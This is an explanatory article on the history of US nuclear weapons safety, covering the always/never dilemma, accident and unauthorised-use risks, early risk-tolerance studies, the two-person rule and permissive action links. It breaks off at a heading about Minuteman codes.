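# Nuclear weapons safety and accidental war: how states came to treat their own arsenals as a hazard

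## How can a nuclear arsenal endanger the country that owns it?

Nuclear weapons safety, in the broad sense, is the effort to prevent a country's own nuclear weapons from causing a disaster that its leaders did not intend. States acquire these weapons to deter or fight an enemy, but their soldiers and engineers must store, service and fly them, and stand ready to fire them, often for decades. Throughout that time, the people closest to the weapons are the country's own. An aircraft carrying them may crash, a technician may connect cables in the wrong order, or a radar may show missiles that do not exist. Most of the public evidence about these dangers comes from the United States, which has released accident summaries, laboratory histories and some of its formerly secret safety studies.

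Such a disaster can come about by three routes: an accidental explosion, unauthorised use, and a launch on false warning.

Fire, impact or an electrical fault can set off a nuclear weapon by accident. At worst, this causes a nuclear explosion on the territory of the owner or an ally. If only the ordinary explosive inside the weapon goes off, the accident can still kill bystanders and scatter plutonium, a radioactive metal that can cause cancer when inhaled as fine dust.

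Unauthorised use is the deliberate firing or detonation of a weapon by someone without the authority to order it. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a secret report by the laboratory that engineered American weapons, listed the ways this might happen: a crew acting on bad local information, enemy sabotage, a psychotic act, or the seizure of weapons that the United States had placed with allied forces.

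In a launch on false warning, sensors indicate an attack that is not taking place, a leader believes the warning and orders retaliation, and the forces carry out that valid order with weapons that work as intended.

One kind of failure can also lead to another. The 1961 report listed a crew misjudging a nearby nuclear accident as one cause of unauthorised use, and an explosion at a bomber base during a crisis could easily be mistaken for the start of an attack. Any of these events could therefore lead to accidental war, meaning a war that begins through an accident, an unauthorised act or a false warning, without a prior decision to start one. The remedies, however, have little in common. A switch that survives a fire does not stop an officer who has the right code, and neither the switch nor the code helps a president who has minutes to judge a radar report.

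### Always and never

A government could close all three routes by keeping its weapons disassembled. Nuclear states mostly don't, because doing so would weaken deterrence. An enemy who believes that a surprise attack would prevent retaliation has less reason to hold back. The weapons must therefore always work when the proper authority orders it, and never at any other time. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming the tension between the two requirements the "always/never dilemma". In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that political authorities had asked the American military commands "to do the impossible":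 to be able to strike a great range of Soviet targets at any moment, whatever the circumstances, and never to do so by mistake.

A coded lock shows how "always" and "never" conflict. Suppose a weapon has a lock (the real device is the permissive action link) that blocks the firing circuit until someone enters the right code, but that sticks one time in a hundred even when the code is right. A thief without the code can't fire the weapon, so the lock protects "never". But if the president orders the use of a thousand such weapons, about ten will fail because of their locks, which weakens "always". According to NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, a discussion with the former Sandia director Jill Hruby, the reliability requirement for an American weapon is often 0.9 or above on a scale from 0 to 1. A weapon that would otherwise work 91 times in a hundred still just meets that requirement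 with one such lock, but with two it works only about 89 times in a hundred and falls short.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary switches. Take a switch that fails to close when it should one time in a hundred, and closes when it should not one time in a thousand. Wire two of them in a row, so that current flows only if both close. The chance of an unwanted current falls to one in a million, but the chance of a dud doubles to about two in a hundred. Wire them side by side, so that either one will do, and the dud rate falls to one in ten thousand while the chance of an unwanted current doubles. (All of this assumes that the switches fail independently. A fire that ruins one may well ruin its neighbour, which is why real gains are smaller than the multiplication suggests.)

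Early American designers leaned towards "always". Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history by an engineer who spent three decades on weapon safety, explains that in the 1940s the country had enough nuclear material for only a few bombs and could not risk duds. The designers aimed for fewer than one failure in fifty thousand uses. Some of their parts were commercial goods, such as clock timers from household ovens, so they installed duplicates. A joint committee relaxed the goal to about one failure in a hundred in the early 1950s, once material became more plentiful.

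Procedures can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Feaver (2017) gives the example of pre-delegation, in which a president authorises lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. An enemy can then no longer prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, but more people can fire a weapon without authority or in the confusion of battle.

A weapon can sometimes be made safer without becoming less ready for use. Sandia's 1961 report disputed the belief, which it attributed to "some quarters", that every gain in safety reduces military capability. It argued that careful design could sometimes make a weapon much safer with a negligible loss of capability, and that a safer weapon might even make a higher state of readiness tolerable. The Pentagon handbook adds a technical reason: reliability depends on what has to work, while safety depends on how things fail, and a part can fail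 in a way that leaves the weapon inoperable. Still, added safety parts must work for the warhead to function after a valid order, and they can be complex. Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* describes an electrical strong link, a switch built to keep blocking the firing circuit in an accident, that has 250 separate pieces.

### The parts that matter for safety

The core, or pit, of a modern weapon is a piece of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that cannot sustain a growing chain reaction unless it is compressed. A shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds it. Detonators set off the shell at several points at the same instant, so that the shock travels inward from all sides and compresses the core enough to start a runaway chain reaction. In the arming and firing circuit, arming closes the switches between the detonators and their power source, and firing sends the electrical pulse that sets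 them off.

If the explosive goes off at only one point, it squeezes the core unevenly. According to the Arms Control Association, a rifle bullet or dropping the bomb could cause this. In a weapon with one-point safety, such an explosion produces almost no nuclear yield; American rules set the limit at the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. One-point safety does not help if electricity reaches the detonators by mistake and fires them all together, as they were designed to fire.

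Stray electricity is a danger because designers at Los Alamos chose electrical detonators during the Second World War. Stevens explains that makers of conventional bombs usually leave a gap between the fuse and the main charge. The Los Alamos designers' successors at Sandia put the barrier in the wiring instead, with no gap in the explosives. The weapon's safety therefore depends on that barrier blocking stray current in a fire, a crash or a botched test.

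### From separate cores to sealed pits

For the first ten years this mattered less, because crews usually kept the bomb's core in a separate capsule and inserted it only on the way to a target. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call these "separables" the ultimate in detonation safety, since the weapon did not physically exist until someone assembled it.

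Keeping a bomb's nuclear capsule separate ruled out an accidental nuclear explosion, but the bomb's high explosive could still detonate. In August 1950, a B-29 carrying a bomb without its capsule had trouble with its propellers and landing gear on take-off from Fairfield-Suisun Air Force Base in California, then crashed and burned while trying to land. Firefighters had been at work for 12 to 15 minutes when the high explosive went off. According to the official summary, reprinted in The Defense Monitor's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), the crash and explosion killed nineteen people, including General Travis, for whom the base is now named.

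Stevens writes that under this arrangement the control of nuclear material was "absolute, not probabilistic", except in the case of deliberate, unauthorised human action. Even a rogue officer would first have had to get the capsule from a civilian custodian. This protection ended once the bomb was assembled. Later calculations at Los Alamos indicated that some early bombs, with the core inserted, were much less safe against a one-point explosion than modern rules allow.

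By the early 1950s, mechanical devices could insert the core in flight. Sealed-pit weapons followed around the middle of the decade. Their core sits permanently inside the high explosive, so the military stores and carries them complete. Sandia's 1961 report traces the new posture to three developments, none of them related to safety. Sealed pits used scarce nuclear material more efficiently. The growing stockpile had become a burden to maintain, so designers aimed for "wooden bombs", weapons that needed little or no upkeep. And faster Soviet bombers and missiles had cut the warning time, which led commanders to keep part of the arsenal ready for use within minutes, too little time for a crew to assemble a weapon.

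Keeping the core separate from the weapon had been a safety rule that anyone could understand and check. Once the core was sealed in, peacetime safety depended on what the 1961 report called "secondary methods", which were explosive and core designs with one-point safety, and arming systems that would not operate prematurely. The safety of these engineered methods was a matter of probability. Stevens reports that the earliest sealed-pit requirements set the acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear detonation between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. The present limit, in the Pentagon handbook, is one in a million for each credible accident. Nobody can test enough weapons in enough crashes to confirm a figure like that directly. Engineers instead assert that a weapon meets the requirement based on its design, limited tests and expert judgement, as Brewer (2018) acknowledges in *Modern U.S.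 Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, a Sandia presentation.

As a young Army officer in 1952 or 1953, Stevens watched soldiers rehearse the final electrical test of a warhead on a training model with inert explosive. When a reading showed that battery power had reached the circuit too early, a technician pulled out the arming plug to make the weapon safe. This fired the detonators. On a real warhead, Stevens writes, hundreds of pounds of high explosive would have killed everyone in the bunker. There would have been no nuclear explosion because the nuclear capsule went in at a later step, whereas in a sealed-pit weapon the core would already have been in place.

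The changeover left many older weapons in service in 1961, and Sandia's report called them an anomaly. They had been very safe under the old routine, mainly because their cores were kept separate, but a bomb on alert had to have its core inside.

### Civilians who design, soldiers who hold

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the development, production and peacetime custody of American nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Its weapons work passed in the 1970s to the Energy Research and Development Administration and then to the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) now runs it. Three laboratories design the weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Livermore, in California, are responsible for the nuclear explosive. Sandia, also in New Mexico, engineers most of the rest, including the arming and firing systems and their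 safety devices.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the most senior officers of the armed services, advise the president and the secretary of defence. The Strategic Air Command, part of the Air Force, flew the long-range bombers and later also manned the land-based intercontinental missiles. Until it was dissolved in 1992, it held a large share of the weapons on alert, and therefore much of the risk.

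Civilian custody of US nuclear weapons ended in stages. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a White House paper, records that some non-nuclear components went to bases in Britain in August 1950, and that more followed to ships and overseas bases under military control. Under a 1956 agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense, weapons would pass to the military once certain commanders, including the head of the Strategic Air Command, declared a defence emergency. Sealed pits removed the remaining reason for civilian custody, because a custodian could no longer hand over the bomb and hold back the core. Today the military has custody of a weapon for most of its life.

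Civilians kept responsibility for the design. NNSA's *Development and Production Manual* names a 1953 agreement between the AEC and the Department of Defense as the basic document on the division of work. The agreement followed a hard quarrel that might have left the commission with only the nuclear parts. Stevens credits Donald Quarles, then president of Sandia, with preventing this. Had Quarles lost, the military would have taken over the fuzing and most of the arming system, where much of the later safety work took place.

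The people who own a nuclear weapon are not the ones who designed it or who answer for the safety of its design. The Department of Energy's *Dual-Agency/Joint Responsibilities* sets out the department's continuing duty to take part in health and safety decisions, even for weapons in military custody. Plummer and Greenwood, both of Sandia, say the main reason for keeping the laboratories under a civilian department is to give safety an equal footing with wartime performance. Stevens sees a more practical advantage, which is that laboratory engineers stay for whole careers and live with their old designs, while officers and Pentagon appointees soon move on. These are insiders' accounts, and Sandia had its own position to defend, but the structure did create a group of experts who could object to a weapon from outside the chain of command that wanted it.

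### What the Pentagon counts as an accident

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Accident Response Procedures (NARP)* (2013), a manual last amended in 2020, defines a nuclear weapon accident, code-named Broken Arrow, as an unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their radiological components that results in any of the following:

- an accidental or unauthorised launch, firing or use, by American or American-supported forces, that could create a risk of war;
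- the loss or destruction of a weapon or radiological component, including one that a crew jettisons;
- an explosion, a nuclear detonation or radioactive contamination, or a greater chance of one;
- the burning or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon or radiological component;
- a hazard to the public, "actual or implied";
- damage from an act of God or from unfavourable conditions.

The definition is broad and mostly covers events far short of a nuclear explosion. A bomb dropped into the sea counts even if nothing explodes. Using similar wording, a 1981 Pentagon review counted thirty-two accidents between 1950 and 1980, none with any nuclear yield. The reviewers still had to judge which events qualified. In 1966 a warhead came off its missile aboard the frigate USS *Luce*, fell about eight feet and was dented. The reviewers classed this as a "significant incident" and left it off the list.

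The manual also directs officials to treat every nuclear weapon accident as a hostile act until the Federal Bureau of Investigation has shown otherwise. That is sensible if the worry is theft or sabotage. It also shows that the country that owns a burning weapon may not know in the first hours whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

The definition does not cover false alarms. If a president ordered missiles launched against an attack that existed only on a radar screen, the launch would not count as accidental or unauthorised under the manual, because the order would be valid and the crews would be right to obey it. The thirty-two cases therefore do not measure how often a false warning has brought the country close to war.

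## Who first studied the risk of accidental and unauthorised detonation, and what did they find?

In June 1955 the Army's Office of Special Weapons Development, at Fort Bliss in Texas, finished a secret study of how many accidental nuclear explosions the United States could tolerate. Its staff listed the country's major catastrophes of the previous fifty years and estimated the size of nuclear explosion that would have done about as much harm as each. They then plotted how often disasters of each size had happened. They reasoned that because the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate. They set that rate as the limit for wartime and allowed about a tenth as many explosions in peacetime.

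No copy of the Army study seems to be public. Its figures survive in *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons*, a 1957 report by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the joint military agency for nuclear weapons. People often call this the Sandia report because the agency's Field Command was at Sandia Base, but Sandia Corporation did not write it. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons. The peacetime limits are below.

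| Yield of the weapon | Accidental explosions allowed per year |
|---|---|
| Above 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 |

Added together, these limits permit about six accidental nuclear explosions a century, most of them below one kiloton.

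The Army's limits covered the whole arsenal, but a designer needs a limit for a single weapon. The 1957 report calculated one by multiplying the allowed yearly rate by the life of a weapon, assumed to be ten years, and dividing by the number of weapons of that size. The censor removed the stockpile numbers, but if there were, for example, a thousand weapons above ten megatons, the limit for each would be 1/100,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or one in ten million over its life. The report recommended the same figure for all stored weapons above one kiloton.

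The author set much looser limits for weapons loaded on aircraft or standing on launchers, using the wartime rates because a country that wants to be able to retaliate "must accept some degree of risk". For the smallest weapons, these rates made an accidental explosion within ten years almost certain, so the author tightened them. The final limits for ready weapons were one in 50,000 for those above ten kilotons and one in 10,000 for those below. The permitted risk for a large bomb was therefore 200 times higher on a bomber than in a bunker, although bombers can crash. Even the tightened limits left a 22% chance of at least one accidental explosion in ten years among ready weapons of one to ten kilotons. The author assumed that only a tenth of the stockpile would be ready at any time, but warned that new operating plans could make this assumption wrong.

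Military requirements of the period usually set a limit on component failure "exclusive of human error". The author thought this gave an unrealistic picture of safety, and assumed that human error would cause ten times as many premature detonations as component failure. This assumption rested partly on what the report calls educated guesses.

### Is a natural disaster the right yardstick?

Martin Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, interprets these limits as requiring that accidental nuclear explosions kill no more Americans in an average year than natural disasters do. The 1957 report never states this rule, but the limits roughly fit it. The area that an explosion destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a bomb ten times as powerful destroys about 4.6 times the area, and its limit should be about 4.6 times stricter. The Army's limits tighten by a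 factor of four to seven at each step.

Hellman, a Stanford professor who does not endorse the rule, worked backwards from the strictest limit to the death toll it implied. If natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year, a chance of 1 in 100,000 implies that one bomb above ten megatons would kill 50 million people, roughly a third of the population at the time. He took this as a sign of sloppy work, but his calculation left out that the peacetime limits were set at a tenth of the natural-disaster rate. Including that factor reduces the implied toll to 5 million, which is high but not absurd for a bomb of that size near a large city.

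The rule has worse problems, and the 1957 report identifies some of them. People tend to accept an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas after a nuclear accident they would probably blame the military and the scientists, and might force cuts in the weapons programme. An enemy might also attack in the confusion, or American commanders might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. The report lists both dangers, yet its limits assume that only one weapon explodes.

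That omission could matter more than everything the limits count. Hellman applied the natural-disaster rule to an all-out nuclear war that kills 100 million Americans, and found that it would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000. If one accidental explosion in a thousand led to such a war, then at six explosions a century there would be a war about every 17,000 years, roughly twelve times as often as the rule allows.

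### The Air Force safety group and the first sensing devices

While the 1957 report was being prepared, other officers were looking for faults in particular weapons. Early that year Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force and a former president of Sandia, visited Sandia Base. He was reportedly worried about the sealed-pit warhead for the Genie, an air-defence missile for fighter aircraft. A board of officers under a Navy captain, William Klee, spent about six weeks examining fourteen sealed-pit projects and made eighteen recommendations, some of them for fundamental changes to Sandia's designs. Stevens recalls that people at Sandia accused the board of nit-picking and "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratory spent the next year working out remedies.

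Within two months of the board's report, the Air Force had set up a permanent safety organisation at Kirtland Air Force Base, next to Sandia. Its study group included officers from the commands that flew, moved and stored the weapons, and a voting member from Sandia. The group finished thirteen studies in its first year and about seventy studies and reviews by June 1960.

In January 1958 Stevens, then a new project engineer, briefed this group on the warhead for the first American long-range ballistic missiles. He explained that the warhead's electrical system was inert until it received two separate 28-volt signals, which would come only after launch. The officers were not reassured, and they added a standard paragraph to their report warning that anyone who knew the circuits could set off a full nuclear explosion, given a little equipment, a little time and the intent. They relied on guards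 to prevent this.

Stevens's supervisor, Bob Peurifoy, wanted a remedy inside the warhead. He had one of the arming lines fitted with a pair of switches that would close only under the acceleration of a real flight. Such a switch became known as an environmental sensing device. Someone with a battery can supply 28 volts, but would find it much harder to imitate a missile launch. Kits for adding the switches were to reach the Air Force by August 1959.

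Army engineers who were designing the equipment that connected the same warhead to the Jupiter missile objected to Peurifoy's switches. At first the switches were to close during re-entry, just when that equipment had to work. Peurifoy's team turned them round so that they closed during launch instead, but according to Stevens, the Army never accepted the need for them. It was worried about reliability, the "always" half of the always/never rule. The switches also had a weakness on the "never" side because, as Weaver points out in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, many ordinary accidents can produce the conditions that a sensor is designed to detect. For example, a sensor that detects falling would also respond to a bomb falling out of a damaged aircraft.

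### Iklé's memorandum and the person with access

Fred Charles Iklé, an analyst at RAND, the Air Force's think tank, studied the danger of a person acting alone. His memorandum of 15 October 1958, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors. He later recalled, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that sometimes a single airman might have had access to a weapon and could have set it off. Deterrence, he wrote, "cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman".

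The sensor Iklé proposed can stop a technician or saboteur from detonating a missile warhead in its bunker, but it can't stop a crew that launches the missile without orders, because the launch itself provides the acceleration the sensor detects. The lock he proposed can stop the crew too, as long as somebody else holds the code.

Stevens says that the memorandum brought the risk to national attention and helped lead to the formal screening of people in critical nuclear jobs. It also contained an early, perhaps the first, proposal for a lock sealed inside the warhead, which the permissive action link later put into practice. Others had started the work on sensors before Iklé. The Air Force group had raised the problem nine months earlier, and on a visit to Sandia he examined hardware already in development. He mainly contributed the proposal for the lock and brought the problem to a wider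 audience.

At Sandia, Carl Carlson, who was in contact with Iklé, was writing the weapons laboratories' own study, which Quarles had requested in July 1957. He concluded that the electrical systems of the weapons and the aircraft offered the best opportunities for improvement. In almost all the bombers, for example, the control box let someone arm a bomb with two simple switch movements. Sandia designed a better box and a second switch, mounted elsewhere in the cockpit, that required another crew member to confirm the intention to release a bomb. The military services at first declined to pay for the new box. The Strategic Air Command's aircraft received the box in 1958 and the second switch in 1959, shortly after the command had begun keeping bombers on ground alert.

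A Pentagon directive of June 1960 extended the Air Force's safety studies to the other services. It required "positive measures" to prevent inadvertent arming or launch, deliberate arming or launch without a proper order, and a nuclear yield in an accident. Stevens connects the rule on deliberate acts with Iklé's main concern.

By October 1961 the laboratories had come to see human behaviour as a bigger problem than equipment failure. Sandia Corporation judged that a nuclear explosion from spontaneous equipment failure was extremely unlikely compared with the other hazards, and called human behaviour the least understood major factor in nuclear safety. It also found that the military was distributing information a saboteur would need. The government planned to build only 100 bombs of one version of the B41, but the first series of a maintenance manual for it ran to 860 copies, with complete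 circuit diagrams and the location of components. Soldiers in the field had little need for such detail, because they now replaced faulty parts instead of repairing them.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

All these people were trying to judge the likelihood of an event that had never happened. They had few records even of ordinary accidents, because the services had no formal reporting system before 1958. The lack of a nuclear explosion could support opposite conclusions. In *Accidental War*, written in 1962, Goldstein and Miller described one school that trusted the military's fail-safe techniques and another that pointed to fifty known weapons failures.

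The Pentagon counted thirty-two accidents in its 1981 review, none with a nuclear yield. If each accident independently carried the same chance *p* of a nuclear explosion, the chance of no nuclear explosion in thirty-two accidents would be (1 − *p*)³². This is about 5% when *p* is 8.9%, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only chances above roughly 9% per accident.

This is an upper bound, and the true chance may be far smaller. The record is consistent with the Pentagon's 1968 limit of one in a million per accident, but supporting that limit in this way would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. In 1961, when Sandia's list had twenty-two entries, the bound was about 13%.

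Even these bounds are too optimistic. Some of the thirty-two accidents involved bombs without their cores, and these provide no evidence about the safety of sealed-pit weapons. If only half of the thirty-two were real tests, the bound rises to 17%. The accidents also differed in severity, and the weapon designs kept changing.

RAND also tried Bayes' rule, which starts with a judgement of how likely each possible answer is and then adjusts those odds to fit the evidence. The statistician Albert Madansky worked on this part of the study. *A History of Bayes' Theorem*, a review of Sharon McGrayne's book on the subject, lists RAND's work on nuclear accidents among the rule's early uses.

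Suppose an analyst in 1981 thought the chance of a nuclear explosion per accident was equally likely to be one in a million or one in ten. After thirty-two accidents without a nuclear explosion, the probability of the one-in-ten estimate falls from 50% to about 3%. If the higher estimate is one in a hundred instead, its probability falls only to 42%. The record makes it unlikely that the weapons are very dangerous, but it is only weak evidence about whether they are moderately dangerous or very safe. To decide between those, an analyst has to depend on the starting judgement, or on evidence about how the weapons behave in fires and crashes.

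The heads of the three weapons laboratories made a related argument in 1959, in a memorandum that Sandia Corporation reprinted. They wrote that nobody could afford enough tests to prove the very high reliability the military wanted, so it made no sense to state such figures as requirements. (Showing 99.5% reliability at 95% confidence takes about 600 firings with no duds.) They proposed to treat the safety figure as a design goal and to judge it by the best available calculations. They had an interest in this, because they were also resisting detailed military instructions on warhead design. But their statistical point was sound, and Sandia's safety engineers came to a similar view in the late 1960s. According to Weaver, the engineers found that too few weapons had been in accidents to give meaningful odds, and turned to studying how components behaved when burned or crushed.

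### Schelling on accidents and decisions

The engineers wanted to prevent an unintended explosion, while Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, asked how one could lead to war. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) argued that an accident, a false alarm or someone's mischief can cause a war only through the decisions it prompts. Governments should therefore try to constrain those decisions as well as prevent accidents.

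Schelling argued that the advantage of striking first makes accidental war more likely. If a country would lose its missiles and bombers by waiting an hour, its leaders may feel that they have to act on an ambiguous report, and knowing that the enemy's leaders feel the same pressure gives them another reason to hurry. If enough of the force can survive an attack, they can wait for better evidence, and the enemy has less reason to fear a hasty attack. Schelling therefore did not assume that fewer weapons would mean less danger, since a small, vulnerable force might have fewer accidents but make both sides quicker to shoot. He also wanted the two governments to prepare ways to reassure each other after an accident, and to stand down together once both had gone on high alert.

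This reasoning applies best to national leaders deciding whether to retaliate. It offers less protection against a rogue crew, which has already made its own decision, and none to people living near a bomb that explodes by accident. Schelling recognised that preventing accidents and preventing accidental war could conflict, and gave the example of airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air at all times. Even if it caused more accidents than keeping the bombers on the ground, he wrote, it might make accidental war less likely, because leaders with part of their force safely in the air have less reason to rush. He estimated neither effect, so he could not show whether the lower risk of war was worth the extra accidents.

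## How is a weapon kept from being used without orders?

If a crew decides to fire without orders, only other people or a lock whose code the crew does not have can stop it. These barriers are known as use control, and they range from guards to coded locks inside some warheads.

### Guards, pairs and sealed cards

Custody keeps a weapon away from people who have no duty to be near it, and the two-person rule guards against misuse by those who do. The rule requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever anyone comes near a nuclear weapon or its controls. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of nine nuclear states, describes several arrangements that go by this name. Two people may have to act at the same moment or enter separate parts of a code, a second official may have to confirm an order, or separate chains of command may have to release the missile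 and the warhead. On an American missile submarine, the captain and the executive officer each have their own combination to a double safe that holds the firing key, and a launch takes four officers.

The Air Force uses a vote to control the launch of its land-based Minuteman missiles. Each squadron of fifty missiles has five crews of two officers, and two crews must turn their keys to launch, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The vote can improve both sides of the always/never rule. Suppose an attack has one chance in ten of killing any given crew, and each crew has one chance in a thousand of turning its keys without a valid order. If a single crew controlled the missiles, those would be the odds of a failed launch and of an unauthorised one. With five crews and two votes needed, the odds drop to about one in 2,200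 for a failed launch and one in 100,000 for an unauthorised one. As with switches, these figures hold only if the crews fail independently. A forged order good enough to fool one crew would probably fool them all. Lewis and Tertrais note that in some circumstances a single crew can launch all fifty missiles.

The services also screen people before giving them access to weapons, and withdraw access from those who become unreliable. These rules depend on people following them. Three launch officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota once fell asleep in a rest area with classified code devices in their possession. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force barred them from missile duty and disciplined six more officers, including two squadron commanders. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, wrote that crews in the 1970s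 regularly slept on duty, in breach of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it (Blair 2015).

A loyal crew might still obey a forged order to fire, so every order needs authentication. The president, who has the authority to use nuclear weapons but no physical means of firing one, uses a card with a code that changes daily. The code proves to the command centre at the Pentagon that the caller is the president, but it doesn't unlock any weapons. The centre then sends the forces a message of about 150 characters, and at least two people at the receiving end compare it with a sealed card from a safe. Launch crews have most of the means of firing a weapon, but they need this message for both the authority to fire and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authenticating codes, which show that an order is legitimate, from enabling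 codes, which make the weapon usable.

These safeguards do not restrain the president. Knight-Boyle writes that an American president needs nobody's approval to order a nuclear strike, and former defence secretary William Perry has said that the secretary cannot stop the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but that check depends on which officer receives it. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have questioned an order that came without a crisis to explain it.

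### Weapons in allied hands

Around 1960, some American nuclear weapons in Europe were on NATO allies' aircraft and missiles. American law required the United States to keep control of the weapons, and members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, went to inspect the arrangements. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reproduces an account of the visit on a Columbia University web page. At a German airfield, the inspectors found an aircraft ready to take off with fully operational nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without orders, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, told him to shoot the bomb. The details are hazy, according to the account, but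 the inspectors, who had seen much the same in Turkey, left thinking that American control was inadequate and possibly illegal.

Sandia and Los Alamos worked out a technical answer, a coded switch inside the warhead of the kind Iklé had proposed in 1958. President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to review how quickly the government could fit such locks in Europe. Wiesner's memorandum of 29 May 1962, which is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), lists four things a lock might achieve, each harder than the one before:

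- stopping a single psychotic individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat;
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures gave some protection against a lone psychotic, and that the available locks would make that protection "probably decisive". The locks would also deter troops from using the weapons without authority. But protecting against seizure would require a device, not yet developed, that made the weapon destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

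The military strongly opposed the locks. According to Bellovin's lecture slides, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), officers resented the idea that they could not be trusted and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the device was simple and would not make the weapon itself more likely to fail. The weapon would not work if the number never arrived, but he considered this "a communication and management problem". He was probably right about the hardware, but the communication problem would have mattered more to a commander whose headquarters had just been destroyed.

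Wiesner also offered a solution. Any level of command could hold the code, from a distant headquarters to the American custodian standing beside the weapon. If the custodian held it, the weapon would be as ready as before but no better controlled. The strength of such a lock therefore depends on who holds the code, which a government can change without touching the weapon.

Wiesner set out five possible programmes. The smallest would cover the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would take until June 1963. The largest would cover the weapons assigned to both allied and American forces in NATO, including those based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, and would take until August 1964. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the largest and ordered urgent research into better locks.

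The order did not cover the bombers and missiles in the United States. NATO came first because foreign crews were sitting in the cockpits, Congress had complained, and Soviet troops might overrun weapons near the front. But a rogue American commander was a risk outside Europe too. A general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, later said, "I used to worry that General Power was not stable." According to Bellovin, the generals finally accepted the locks because they could move locked weapons closer to the front without fearing that the enemy would capture and use them.

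Installation was slow. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. When two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many battlefield weapons were still unlocked and that some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. According to Bellovin's Columbia University page, the programme ended about two years later, some twelve years behind Wiesner's schedule.

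### From combination locks to coded devices

These locks are officially called permissive action links (PALs). The earliest were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Depending on the weapon, they blocked the space where the crew had to insert a part, interrupted an electrical circuit, or covered the arming controls. Later ones had four digits, so that two people could each know half the combination. Electromechanical switches followed. Missile crews entered the code through a portable box, and some bomber crews could enter it from the cockpit.

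Later PALs take six or twelve digits and accept several different codes. A headquarters can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked, use a training code that gives a realistic response without unlocking anything, or send a code that disables the weapon.

Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, a student paper from MIT, notes that the combination locks allowed any number of attempts. Later PALs disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. A thief who could try ten six-digit codes before that happened would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding the right one. Designers also moved the lock deep inside the weapon. From 1961, Livermore worked on making a weapon unusable if anyone tampered with its lock. Wiesner had found this protection against seizure missing. After tampering, the weapon has to go back to the factory.

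Experts disagree about how much protection this gives. Bellovin's page quotes an assessment from the 1980s that even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate a weapon with the newest PALs. The political scientist Vipin Narang is more cautious, writing in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (2019) that modern PALs are difficult but not impossible to bypass, and that they only delay use. The question had little relevance for much of the Cold War because old locks stayed in service for so long. In 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

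The Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles because nobody was likely to capture a submarine, no foreign troops had custody of its weapons, and a code might not reach it underwater. Until 1997, an American submarine crew that had lost contact with the government could technically launch its missiles.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

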